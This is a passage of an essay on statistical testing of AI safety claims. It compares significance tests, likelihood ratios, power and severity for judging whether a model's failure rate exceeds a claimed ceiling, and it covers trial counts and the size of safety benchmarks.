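Suppose the two failures came in consecutive conversations. If the trials are independent and have the same failure rate, every pair of positions is equally probable, so the chance that two failures in 1,000 trials are adjacent is 0.2%. That chance is the same at every failure rate, so no rival rate can explain the result better. An evaluator would still be right to read both conversations and look for a common cause, such as two nearly identical prompts. Under Pearson's principle, they could not reject the assumption of independent trials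 until they had thought of such a cause, but the improbable result gives them a reason to look for one.

### Two hypotheses that both fit badly

Christensen devised an example to show how testing one hypothesis differs from choosing between two. There are four possible results, and the hypotheses, here called A, B and C, give them these probabilities:

| Result | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
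| 1 | 0.980 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

He first considers only A and B. His P-value is the total probability of all results at least as improbable as the observed one. If result 2 occurs, the P-value is 0.010 under A (0.005 each for results 2 and 3) and 0.002 under B, so a 1% test rejects both hypotheses. But result 2 is five times as probable under A as under B, so anyone who had to choose between them on this evidence should choose A. If result 4 occurs instead, the P-value under A is 0.020, so the 1% test does not reject A, even though the result is 90 times as probable under B.

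Christensen concludes that Fisher's test checks whether a model fits the data and is the wrong tool for choosing between two models. Result 2 is strange under both A and B, and saying so is more informative than choosing A over B. The result is no longer strange when he adds C, which makes it 40 times as probable as A does. By rejecting both A and B, the test had correctly indicated that a hypothesis was missing.

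The same thing can happen with failure counts. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a critic says it is 1 in 100, and the evaluator finds two failures in 1,000 trials. The P-value is 0.0047 for the developer's claim and 0.0027 for the critic's, which is the chance of two or fewer failures when ten are expected. Both are below 1%, so the evaluator can reject both claims. A direct comparison would favour the developer, because two failures are about twice as probable at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 100. But they are far more probable at 1 in 500 than at either of those rates. An evaluator who compared only the two stated rates would have reported mild support for a safety claim that the data contradict.

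### The argument from members of Congress

Fisher's reasoning resembles *modus tollens*, a valid form of argument in which a hypothesis is false if it implies that something will not happen and that thing happens. Critics say that the argument is no longer valid when "will not" becomes "probably will not". Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, discusses a well-known example that Pollard and Richardson suggested in 1987 and the psychologist Jacob Cohen developed in 1994. If a person is American, they are probably not a member of Congress. This person is a member of Congress, so they are probably not American. The premises are true, but the conclusion is absurd because every member of Congress is American.

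Widaman defends significance testing by moving the uncertainty to the premise about the evidence. In his version, if the hypothesis is true, a particular pattern will not occur. The evidence shows that the pattern probably did occur, so the hypothesis is probably false. For example, if members of Congress must be American and a visitor's passport looks forged, it is reasonable to conclude that the visitor is probably not a member.

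Widaman's version is sound, but it doesn't describe a test of a low failure rate. If a model fails at most 1 time in 10,000, two failures in 1,000 trials are improbable but still possible, and if the grader is reliable there is no doubt that they occurred. The uncertainty is therefore in the first premise, where the critics put it. Widaman's version does fit a developer's claim that a model never gives a particular harmful answer. If a grader is fairly sure that one response contains that answer, the claim is probably false.

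A better defence explains why the Congress argument fails. Being a member of Congress is very improbable for an American but impossible for anyone else, so the observation rules out the only rival hypothesis. Two failures in 1,000 trials, by contrast, are far more probable under many of the rates above the ceiling than under the claim. The Congress example refutes the general rule that improbable data count against a hypothesis, and it supports Pearson's view that the rivals matter. But it gives no reason to distrust a test of a ceiling, where an excess of failures is evidence for the rates that the claim excludes.

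Widaman accepts some of this himself, since he describes rejection as being in favour of "an acceptable alternative". Spielman (1974) argued in *The Logic of Tests of Significance* that Fisher's pattern of reasoning was far more cogent than its critics had realised but still did not logically support the conclusions researchers drew from it.

### Rejecting a claim but keeping a stronger one

If one claim implies another, anyone who rejects the second should also reject the first. For instance, someone who denies that a model is safe in medical conversations can't consistently believe that it is safe in all conversations. Significance tests can break this rule, which the philosopher Davis Baird (1984) calls the rule of implication in *Tests of Significance Violate the Rule of Implication*. He notes that Popper and Hacking, among others, endorsed it.

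Tests of a single overall ceiling satisfy the rule. "At most 1 in 20,000" implies "at most 1 in 10,000", and any failure count that rejects "at most 1 in 10,000" also rejects "at most 1 in 20,000", because the P-value is smaller at lower rates. The rule can fail when the evaluator uses different tests for related claims. In the test with 1,060 failures in 10 million trials, the one-sided P-value was 0.031, so a 5% test rejects "at most 1 in 10,000". The claim of "exactly 1 in 10,000" needs a two-sided test, which also counts surprisingly low results, and its P-value is about 0.06. The evaluator would reject "at most" and keep "exactly", although a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 is also at most 1 in 10,000.

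The same result can occur when a developer's claim covers several topics. Suppose the developer claims that the model fails in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations on each of ten topics. The evaluator runs 100 trials on each topic and finds only one failure, in a medical conversation. The P-value for the medical claim alone is 0.010, so a 5% test rejects that claim. To test the claim about all ten topics, evaluators often divide the 5% equally among them and reject the claim only if at least one topic's P-value is 0.005 or less. The medical P-value is above that threshold, so the evaluator rejects the claim about medical conversations but keeps the broader claim that includes it.

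Baird's dissertation, *Significance Tests* (1981), traces the problem to a correction that Fisher made in 1922 to the chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what a hypothesis predicts. Fisher adjusted the test for its "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of independent ways the counts could depart from the prediction. Baird interprets this number as a measure of how informative the hypothesis is. He argues that significance tests have since assessed informativeness as well as truth, so evidence may be enough to reject a hypothesis but not to reject a more informative one that implies it.

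The evaluator could follow the rule by rejecting the broad claim whenever a 5% test rejects the claim for any single topic. One failure on a topic is enough for that. But if the model failed at exactly the ceiling rate on every topic, the chance of at least one failure in the 1,000 trials would be 9.5%, so the evaluator would wrongly reject the broad claim almost twice as often as a 5% test allows.

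How much this matters depends on what the evaluator means by rejection. *Statistical tests* (2016), another chapter of Hacking's 1965 book, defines it as concluding that a hypothesis is false. By that definition, the evaluator has contradicted themselves. Hacking also notes that when a great many hypotheses are under test, the best strategy may sometimes reject one with little evidence against it. An evaluator who screens hundreds of narrow claims and follows up every rejection with more trials could reasonably accept some inconsistent verdicts in order to miss fewer unsafe models. Such verdicts are not acceptable when the evaluator is telling the public that a claim is false.

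## Rejecting the claim only when another rate is better supported

Under support-based rejection, the evaluator rejects the claimed ceiling only if some higher failure rate explains the failures much better. This comparison uses what Hacking named the *law of likelihood*, under which data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. In the usual version, the strength of that support is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second.

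People reasoned this way long before the law had a name. In *The law of likelihood* (2016), a chapter of his 1965 book, Hacking imagines an editor who wants to know whether a thirteenth-century fragment of Cicero is a faithful copy. The fragment contains a grammatical mistake that is rare in classical authors but common among medieval copyists. The editor guesses that the fragment is unreliable, because unreliable copies contain such mistakes more often than faithful ones.

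Daniel Bernoulli gave a similar example in 1777. Either a master archer or a novice has shot at a target, and the arrows cluster around the bullseye. Hacking (1972) retells the story in a review of Edwards's book *Likelihood*, and points out that the arrows are better evidence for the master than for the novice, but don't give the probability that the master shot them. Calculating that probability would also require knowing how the shooter was chosen, such as by a coin toss. Likewise, a likelihood ratio between two failure rates does not give the odds on either.

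### The ratios for one, two and three failures

To compare a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the claimed ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator can take the trials one at a time. A failure is ten times as probable at the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 10. A pass is slightly less probable at the higher rate (99.9% instead of 99.99%), so each pass multiplies the ratio by about 0.9991. For two failures and 998 passes, the ratio is

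10² × 0.9991⁹⁹⁸ ≈ 100 × 0.407 ≈ 41

The likelihood ratio of a rival rate p1 to the claimed rate p0, given k failures in n trials, is (p1/p0)ᵏ × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The number of ways to arrange the failures is the same at both rates, so it cancels out.

For each result of 1,000 trials, the table shows the probability at each of three rival rates divided by the probability at the ceiling. A ratio below 1 favours the claim.

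| Rival rate | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 41 | 407 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 49 |

After two failures, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is better supported than the ceiling by about 41 to 1, but the ceiling is better supported than 1 in 100 by about 2 to 1. The best-supported rate is the observed one, 1 in 500, which is better supported than the ceiling by about 60 to 1. After a single failure, the best-supported rate is 1 in 1,000, so no constant rate is better supported than the ceiling by more than about 4 to 1.

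Ratios from independent sets of trials multiply. If another evaluator ran 1,000 more trials and found one failure, the two results together would favour 1 in 1,000 over the ceiling by 41 × 4.1, or about 166 to 1. Edwards preferred to take logarithms of the ratios so that he could add the support from separate experiments.

### Rejecting and comparing

In *Logic of Statistical Inference*, Hacking describes the law as relying on "mere comparisons of support". To turn it into a test, he adds a critical ratio. An evaluator rejects a hypothesis if some rival's likelihood, divided by the hypothesis's own, exceeds that ratio. *Theories of testing* does not set a value for the ratio and says only that a higher one makes the test more stringent.

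With a critical ratio of 8, two failures in 1,000 trials are enough to reject the claim, because that result is 60 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 500 as at the claimed ceiling. A rate of 1 in 100 is also rejected, because the result is about 123 times as likely at 1 in 500. A developer therefore cannot defend the claim by pointing out that a critic's figure of 1 in 100 fits even worse. The rates that are not rejected run from about 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 160. The lower end is close to the limit of 1 in 2,800 from the 5% significance test.

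An evaluator who rejects the claimed rate because 1 in 500 is much better supported does not have to believe that the true rate is 1 in 500. Barnard quotes Hacking as saying that it need not be reasonable to believe the best-supported hypothesis.

The statistician Richard Royall used the same ratios but did not use them to reject claims. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, describes how he separated three questions: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another. Royall used the law of likelihood only for the third. What to believe also depends on the prior odds, and what to do can depend on the consequences of mistakes.

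An evaluator who followed Royall would report that the two failures support a rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000 by 41 to 1, and would leave the verdict to whoever decides on the release. A single comparison, such as the one with 1 in 100, can mislead. Barnard recommended graphing the likelihood of every possible rate, so readers can see which rate the data support best and how precise that estimate is.

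Hacking's rule is for rejecting a claim because of the evidence against it. In *Statistical tests* he distinguishes this from rejecting hypotheses as part of a strategy for testing many at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 990 fail at exactly 1 in 10,000 and ten fail at 1 in 500. A single failure in 1,000 trials favours 1 in 500 over 1 in 10,000 by only 3 to 1, which is weak evidence against any one model. But if the evaluator rejects every model that fails at least once, they will catch 8.6 of the ten unsafe models on average, compared with 5.9 if they wait for two failures. They will also reject about 94 of the models whose claims are true, instead of about five. That may be worthwhile if rejection only means running more trials.

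### When one failure favours the safer rate

In July 2026 Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compared rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 in a test of 520 prompts. With no failures, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate over the lower is 0.77, which favours the lower rate by about 1.3 to 1. With one failure, the ratio doubles to 1.54, because a failure is twice as probable at the higher rate. Neither result is strong evidence, though the single failure is slightly stronger.

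Kaur then varied the rates, keeping the safer one at half of the other. A test with no failures and a test with one failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000, or about 1 in 750. At that rate, 520 passes multiply the ratio by 0.71, which favours the safer rate by 1.41 to 1. One failure doubles the 0.71 to 1.41, which favours the higher rate by the same amount. One failure is stronger evidence than none when the higher rate is below 1.33 in 1,000, and weaker when it is above.

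If the higher rate is about 1 in 375, the passes multiply the ratio by 0.5, which cancels the doubling, and one failure favours neither rate. If the higher rate is above 1 in 375, one failure favours the lower rate. For example, one failure favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 6.8 to 1, because it is closer to the 2.6 failures expected at 0.5% than to the 5.2 expected at 1%.

When failures are very rare, a test of this size with no failures provides almost no evidence about which of two rates is right. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a test with no failures favours the lower rate by only about 1.03 to 1, while one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.95 to 1. When one rate is twice the other, a single failure can never favour the higher rate by more than 2 to 1, however many prompts the evaluator uses, because each pass reduces the ratio.

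That limit comes from comparing rates that differ by a factor of two. A failure can be stronger evidence when the rates are further apart, so one failure in the running example can favour 1 in 1,000 over the ceiling by 4 to 1. But it also favours the ceiling over 1 in 100 by more than 200 to 1.

These comparisons are about how often a model fails. A failure that the evaluator can reproduce is much stronger evidence that the model can fail at all. Kaur warns that confusing the two questions would make one failure in 520 prompts look about 18 times as informative as a test with no failures. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the correct figure is 1.7 times, measured by the logarithms of the likelihood ratios.

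### How large a ratio is large enough

Hacking's rule requires another rate to be *much* better supported because the observed rate, k/n, is always at least as well supported as the ceiling. If a model failed at exactly the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the observed rate in tests of 10 million trials would still be above the ceiling, and so better supported, about half the time.

Convention determines how much better supported the other rate must be. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) reports that Royall called a likelihood ratio above 8 fairly strong evidence and used 32 as the threshold for strong evidence. For comparison, three heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 8 to 1, and five heads in a row by 32 to 1. Another possible threshold is 20, or 1 divided by the usual 5% significance level.

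In the running example, thresholds of 8, 20 and 32 all reject the claim after two failures but not after one, as do the 5% and 1% significance tests. A threshold of 100 would require a third failure. One failure reaches a ratio of 8 only if the test has no more than about 480 trials, which is close to the limit of 512 trials for rejecting the claim after one failure at the 5% level.

The two kinds of test differ more when the evaluator expects many failures. For data that follow a bell curve, Zhang gives a formula that converts a one-sided P-value into a likelihood ratio for the best-supported rival. A P-value of 5% corresponds to a ratio of only 3.9. A ratio of 8 requires a P-value of about 2%, and a ratio of 20 requires about 0.7%. An evaluator who expects hundreds of failures will therefore reject fewer true claims with a threshold of 8 than with a 5% significance test, but miss more false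 ones.

By 1972 Hacking himself doubted that a given ratio always represents the same strength of evidence. He imagined capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2,176, knowing that the numbers start at 1. The best-supported total is 2,176 tanks, and the ratio of its support to that for a total of 3,000 is about 1.4 to 1. Someone measuring a width, with errors that follow a bell curve, could get the same ratio for two possible widths. Hacking had "no inclination" to say that the support was exactly the same in both cases. He thought probabilities do not have this problem, because events of any kind tend to occur equally often if their probabilities are equal.

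Edwards answered that people would learn what the numbers mean by using them. Hacking compares this to getting used to Centigrade by spending a summer in the South of France. Pearson and Neyman had proposed a different solution in 1930, in a passage Mayo quotes in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on her blog, Error Statistics. They wrote that researchers can separate small ratios from large ones only if they know how often such values appear when the hypothesis under test is true.

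By that standard, the same ratio can mean different things even for failure counts. If a model fails at exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that the results will support some higher rate at least 4 times as well as the ceiling is 9.5% in a test of 1,000 trials but about 5% in a test of 10 million. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts Hacking's objection but argues that researchers can calibrate the ratio so that it measures the strength of the evidence.

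### The likelihood of "some higher rate"

If the safety claim is false, the failure rate could be any rate above 1 in 10,000, so the probability of seeing two failures has no definite value. Statisticians call a hypothesis like this *composite*. Barnard quotes Fisher comparing "the likelihood of A or B" to "the income of Peter or Paul", which nobody can know without knowing which man is meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists, who measure evidence by the likelihood ratio, apply the law of likelihood only when the likelihoods have well-defined values.

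Royall therefore refused to weigh most composite hypotheses against each other. His example was a new treatment that worked for 9 of 17 patients, when the old one was believed to work for about 20%. A significance test rejects "at most 20%" with a P-value of about 0.003. But the results support a success rate of 20% about 22 times as strongly as a rate of 90%, which falls within "more than 20%", so Royall would not call them strong evidence for "more than 20%".

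By the same reasoning, an evaluator could not say that two failures in 1,000 trials support "above 1 in 10,000" over "at most 1 in 10,000", because a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 is better supported than a rate of 1 in 100. This is too strict. Claiming that the rate is above 1 in 10,000 does not imply that 1 in 100 is plausible, so the poor fit of that one rate is no reason to doubt the claim.

Zhang, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a law that covers composite hypotheses. It follows from two assumptions:

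- If every rate in one hypothesis is clearly better supported than every rate in another, the data support the better hypothesis.
- If the data support one hypothesis over a rival, they also support anything that the hypothesis implies over that rival.

In the running example, a rate of 1 in 500 is better supported than every rate the claim allows, so the data support "exactly 1 in 500" over the claim. Any rate of exactly 1 in 500 is also above 1 in 10,000, so the data also support "above 1 in 10,000" over the claim.

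Zhang measures the strength of support by dividing the highest likelihood in one hypothesis by the highest in the other. This gives 91 to 1 in Royall's medical example and 60 to 1 for the two failures. For a test with no failures, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1 in favour of the safety claim. A failure rate of zero, which the claim allows, makes that result certain, but rates just above the claimed ceiling still make it 90.5% probable. Zhang acknowledges that the two assumptions establish only which hypothesis the data support, and that measuring the strength of that support with this ratio is a further choice.

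This choice favours the higher rates, because all of them are judged by the one that fits best. The main alternative is to average the likelihood over the higher rates, but the result depends on how much weight each rate gets. With equal weights on 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 100, two failures count against the ceiling by about 34 to 1. If the evaluator spreads the weight evenly over every rate from 1 in 10,000 to 100%, the same two failures favour the ceiling by about 4.5 to 1, because nearly all the weight falls on rates that would have produced far more than two failures. Zhang objects to averaging because the weights come from outside the data. Whatever weights the evaluator chooses, the averaged ratio against the ceiling cannot exceed Zhang's figure of 60 to 1.

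### Explanations missing from the list

Comparing failure rates can also go wrong when the true explanation is not among those compared. *G.A. Barnard*, another post on Mayo's blog, reproduces an exchange about this from a 1959 meeting of statisticians. Barnard argued that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that the list can always be completed by adding "something else", although he admitted that the probability of the data under this catch-all would be particularly vague. Barnard then asked how probable heads is on a penny toss if the hypothesis is "something else". He concluded that likelihood can give the odds for one hypothesis against another, but not against "the rest of the universe".

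Leaving a failure rate out of the comparison cannot make the evidence against the ceiling look stronger than it is. Two failures in 1,000 trials are 60 times as probable at a rate of 1 in 500 as at the ceiling, and adding more rates does not reduce that ratio. The evidence can look too strong if the evaluator leaves out an explanation under which the safety claim is true. Suppose the model never fails, but the grader wrongly marks 1 in 500 harmless conversations as failures. Two apparent failures in 1,000 trials then have a probability of 27%, the same as if the model itself failed at 1 in 500. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the evaluator cannot use the failure count to choose between them and would have to read the two conversations.

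Hacking's rule therefore needs the same assumptions about the grader and the trials as a significance test does. Barnard's question has the advantage of making the evaluator consider what else could have produced the count, instead of assuming that the best-supported rate on the list explains it.

### Searching for a rival after the test

Mayo's main objection is that a likelihood ratio does not by itself control how often people will draw the wrong conclusion. The law of likelihood allows them to construct a rival hypothesis that fits the results after seeing them. In Royall's own example, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds is 52 times as well supported as the hypothesis that the deck is normal. Any other card would have given the same ratio for a different trick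 deck, so a person who reasoned this way would find strong evidence against every normal deck.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by naming one rival rate before the test. If the model fails at exactly the ceiling, the chance of a ratio of at least r in favour of that rival is at most 1/r. This is because each result that gives such a ratio is at least r times as probable under the rival as at the ceiling. Those results have a total probability of at most 1 under the rival, so their total probability at the ceiling is at most 1/r. A model at the ceiling would therefore produce a ratio of 8 or more at most 12.5% of the time. In the running example, with 1 in 1,000 as the rival, it would do so 0.47% of the time.

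Mayo points out that this protection weakens as the evaluator adds more hypotheses. But with a single failure count, it holds even if the evaluator picks the rival rate after seeing the result. In the running example, it takes at least two failures for any higher rate to be better supported than the ceiling by 8 to 1. An evaluator who had named 1 in 500 in advance would also have reached that ratio with two or more failures. Choosing the rate afterwards therefore produces no extra rejections.

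The protection fails when the evaluator searches through topics as well as rates. Suppose again that a developer claims a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 on each of ten topics, and that the only failure in 100 trials per topic is in a medical conversation. The medical trials alone favour 1 in 100 over the ceiling by about 37 to 1, which exceeds Royall's threshold for strong evidence. All 1,000 trials together favour any other single rate over the ceiling by at most about 4 to 1. If the model fails at exactly the ceiling on every topic, the chance that at least one topic will produce a ratio of 37 or more is 9.5%. For a single topic named in advance, that chance is at most 1 in 37, or 2.7%.

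Royall accepted the result about the trick deck but denied that it was a problem. He argued that drawing the ace of diamonds is evidence for a deck of 52 aces over a normal deck, but not enough to convince someone who had good reason to think such a deck very improbable. On his view, error rates matter for deciding what to do, not for interpreting the evidence. He could likewise say that 37 to 1 is the correct ratio for medical conversations, and that an evaluator with no reason to expect trouble there should be slow to conclude that there is any.

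Mayo replies that this cannot distinguish an evaluator who predicted the medical failures from one who noticed them afterwards. Both are considering the same hypothesis, and it may be believable, but the evaluator who picked it out of the results has not seriously tested it. She adds that appealing to prior beliefs leaves the correction to the person most likely to be biased. People often find an explanation convincing even when they made it up to fit the data.

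Mayo is right that the search matters, but an evaluator can allow for it without calculating an error rate. If they had no reason to suspect medical conversations in particular, they started with the hypothesis that one of the ten topics, an unknown one, had a failure rate of 1 in 100. The ratio is 37 if that topic is the medical one and 0.37 if it is any of the other nine. Weighting all ten equally gives an average of about 4 to 1, the same as the best ratio for one failure in the whole test. Readers can check this correction only if the evaluator recorded before the test which topics they would examine.

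## Choosing the sample size with a specific unsafe rate in mind

An evaluator who chooses a specific unsafe failure rate before the test can also calculate how likely the test is to detect a model that fails at that rate. If that probability is too low, they can plan more trials. Jerzy Neyman and E. S. Pearson built their theory of testing around this calculation.

An evaluator makes a *type I error* by rejecting a safety claim that is true, and a *type II error* by failing to reject one that is false. The *power* of a test against a particular unsafe rate is the probability that the test will reject the claim if that is the true rate. In the running example, the evaluator runs 1,000 trials and rejects the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 if there are two or more failures. The chance of a type I error is then at most 0.47%. The power is 26% against a rate of 1 in 1,000 and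 over 99% against 1 in 100, so saying that a test "has high power" is meaningless without specifying the rate it is meant to detect.

A safety claim fits Neyman–Pearson theory more naturally than Fisher's. Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, point out that a Fisherian test strictly needs a hypothesis with an exact value, whereas a Neyman–Pearson test can use a hypothesis that covers a range, such as every failure rate up to a ceiling.

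### The same rule for every unsafe rate

Rules with the same chance of a false rejection can differ greatly in how well they detect unsafe models. For example, an evaluator could look at only the first 47 conversations and reject the claim if any of them fails. That rule would also reject a true claim at most 0.47% of the time, but its power against a rate of 1 in 1,000 is only 4.6%.

Neyman and Pearson proved that the most powerful rule rejects the claim after the results with the highest likelihood ratios in favour of the unsafe rate. For example, a rule might reject the claim whenever the ratio is above 10. Replacing some of the results that lead to rejection with others that have the same total probability at the ceiling can only reduce the power, because every result removed is more than ten times as probable at the unsafe rate as at the ceiling, while every result added is at most ten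 times as probable.

For any unsafe rate above the ceiling, the likelihood ratio rises with each extra failure. "Reject at k or more failures" is therefore the most powerful rule against every such rate. An evaluator worried about a rate of 1 in 1,000 would use the same rule as one worried about 1 in 100, or as a follower of Fisher who names no alternative. The evaluator still needs a specific unsafe rate to judge whether the test is likely enough to detect it to be worth running.

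With 1,000 trials, a 5% test can reject the claim only after at least two failures, so its chance of a false rejection is far below 5%. In theory, the evaluator could raise that chance to 5.0% by tossing a coin after a single failure and rejecting the claim on heads. This would also raise the power against a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 26% to 45%. But few people would accept a release decision that depended on a coin toss, and the evaluator can get more power by running more trials.

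### How many trials to run

The table shows how often a test that rejects the claim after two or more failures would reject it for different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | 300 trials | 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the claim is true) | 0.04% | 0.47% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 26% | 80% |
| 1 in 500 | 12% | 59% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 99.95% | over 99.9% |

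Researchers often aim for 80% power. At that level, an evaluator who only needs to catch a failure rate of 1 in 100 needs about 300 trials, while one who needs to catch 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000. The 1,000-trial test would have about a 75% chance of missing a model that fails ten times as often as claimed.

More trials also make each failure less surprising. Two failures in 1,000 trials favour a rate of 1 in 1,000 over the ceiling by 41 to 1, but two in 3,000 trials favour it by only about 7 to 1. The larger test is much more likely to catch an unsafe model, but its rejection of the claim after exactly two failures rests on weaker evidence.

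The closer the unsafe rate is to the ceiling, the more failures the evaluator needs to distinguish the two rates. With a 5% limit on false rejections and 80% power, a test that rejects the claim after one failure can detect only rates at least 31 times the ceiling. Requiring two failures lowers that multiple to about 8.4, and requiring three lowers it to about 5.2. To detect a rate of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the ceiling, the evaluator would need about 91,000 trials and would reject the claim if 15 or more failed.

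Comparing two models takes more data still, because chance affects both results. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench reached 22.6%. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, whereas just over 1,800 trials would be enough to test one model with a true rate of 1% against a fixed ceiling of 0.5%. Kaur's figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, not on the quality of the suites or what they measure. XSTest, for example, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

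Evaluators should also calculate power from the number of trials they actually get. If a software fault destroys 400 of an evaluator's 1,000 conversations, the power against a rate of 1 in 1,000 falls from 26% to 12%. Barnard made a similar point about the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which photographed stars to measure how far the Sun bends their light. Bad weather left the astronomers with fewer usable photographs than planned. According to Mayo's *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* (2018), Barnard said that anyone "would be greeted with derision" for proposing to shrink the stated errors because a repeat might produce more images.

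### How large an excess the failures indicate

Power describes the test before anyone sees the result. Once the evaluator has found two failures, they want to know how far above the claimed ceiling the rate is likely to be. Mayo addresses this with *severity*, a measure of how well a test has probed a particular conclusion.

The idea follows from Mayo and Cox's principle that data are strong evidence against a hypothesis only if, were the hypothesis correct, the test would very probably have given a result that fitted it better. To assess the conclusion "the rate is above 1 in 2,000", the evaluator supposes that the rate is exactly 1 in 2,000 and calculates the chance of fewer than two failures. That chance, 0.91, is the conclusion's severity. For "above 1 in 1,000", the severity is only 0.74, because a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce two or more failures about a quarter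 of the time.

| Conclusion from 1,000 trials | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.9998 |
| Above 1 in 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Above 1 in 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Above 1 in 500 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

After two failures, the evaluator has good grounds for saying the rate is above 1 in 2,000, but much weaker grounds for saying it is above 1 in 1,000. Three failures would support the second conclusion about as strongly as two support the first.

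A test with high power against a particular failure rate is very likely to reject the claim at that rate, but it will often reject the claim at much lower rates too. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the rate is at least that high, a common misreading that calculating severity helps prevent. For example, the 1,000-trial test will almost certainly reject the claim if the rate is 1 in 100. But after two failures, the severity of "above 1 in 100" is only 0.0005, because a model with that rate would almost always have failed more than twice.

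Calculating severity also keeps a large test from making a trivial excess look important. If a model fails 1,060 times in 10 million trials, a test at the 5% level rejects the claim that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But the conclusion that the rate is more than 10% above that limit has a severity of only 0.11. The largest excess that the data support with a severity of 0.95 is less than 1%.

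Severity uses a standard calculation. The severity of "above 1 in 2,000" is 1 minus the P-value for a ceiling of 1 in 2,000, and the rate at which the severity reaches 0.95 is the lower confidence limit. Like the P-value, severity counts results that did not occur, so anyone who objects to that will object to severity too. It is not the probability that the conclusion is true. It also differs from the likelihood ratio, since two failures fit a rate of 1 in 500 better than any other, yet the severity of "above 1 in 500" is only 0.41. Severity is most useful for making an evaluator who rejects the claim state how large an excess the test has detected.

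### Showing that the rate is low

If clouds had blurred every photograph in 1919, the astronomers testing Einstein's prediction that starlight bends would have found no bending. This would not have been evidence against the prediction, because they would probably have found none whether or not the light bent. *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference* uses this example to show why a positive result can support an effect even when a negative result from the same instruments would not count against it. Mayo and Cox report that Neyman similarly thought it "dangerous" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed when the test had little chance of detecting an important departure from it.

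To show that a failure rate is low, an evaluator has to run a test that would probably have found failures if the rate were high. The usual shortcut is the *rule of three*. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At a rate of 3/n, the evaluator would expect three failures and would have about a 5% chance of seeing none. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 1 in 334, and it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

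Each observed failure raises the upper limit, to about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. In the running example, two failures in 1,000 trials give an upper limit of about 1 in 159.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this reasoning to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They note that evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely show with statistical rigour that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. Their test assumes at the start that the capability is present, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims the model is safe. They derive exact tests, power curves, and a sequential version that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

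Power here means the chance that a safe model will pass. Suppose an evaluator runs 30,000 trials and accepts the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 only if there are no failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses is ten times safer than it needs to be, but it has only a 74% chance of passing. If the evaluator instead runs about 47,400 trials and allows one failure, the model's chance of passing rises to 92%. A model that fails at exactly 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing either test.

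A test can be too small to compare two models but large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur makes this point about the same eight suites. None has 80% power to detect a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, but seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight contains.

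### Testing many kinds of harm at once

Developers often make separate claims about many kinds of harm, and every extra test is another chance to reject a true claim. Suppose a model's failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 in each of 50 categories, and the evaluator runs the 1,000-trial test on each. Each test has a 0.47% chance of a false rejection, so if the results are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection across all 50 is 21%.

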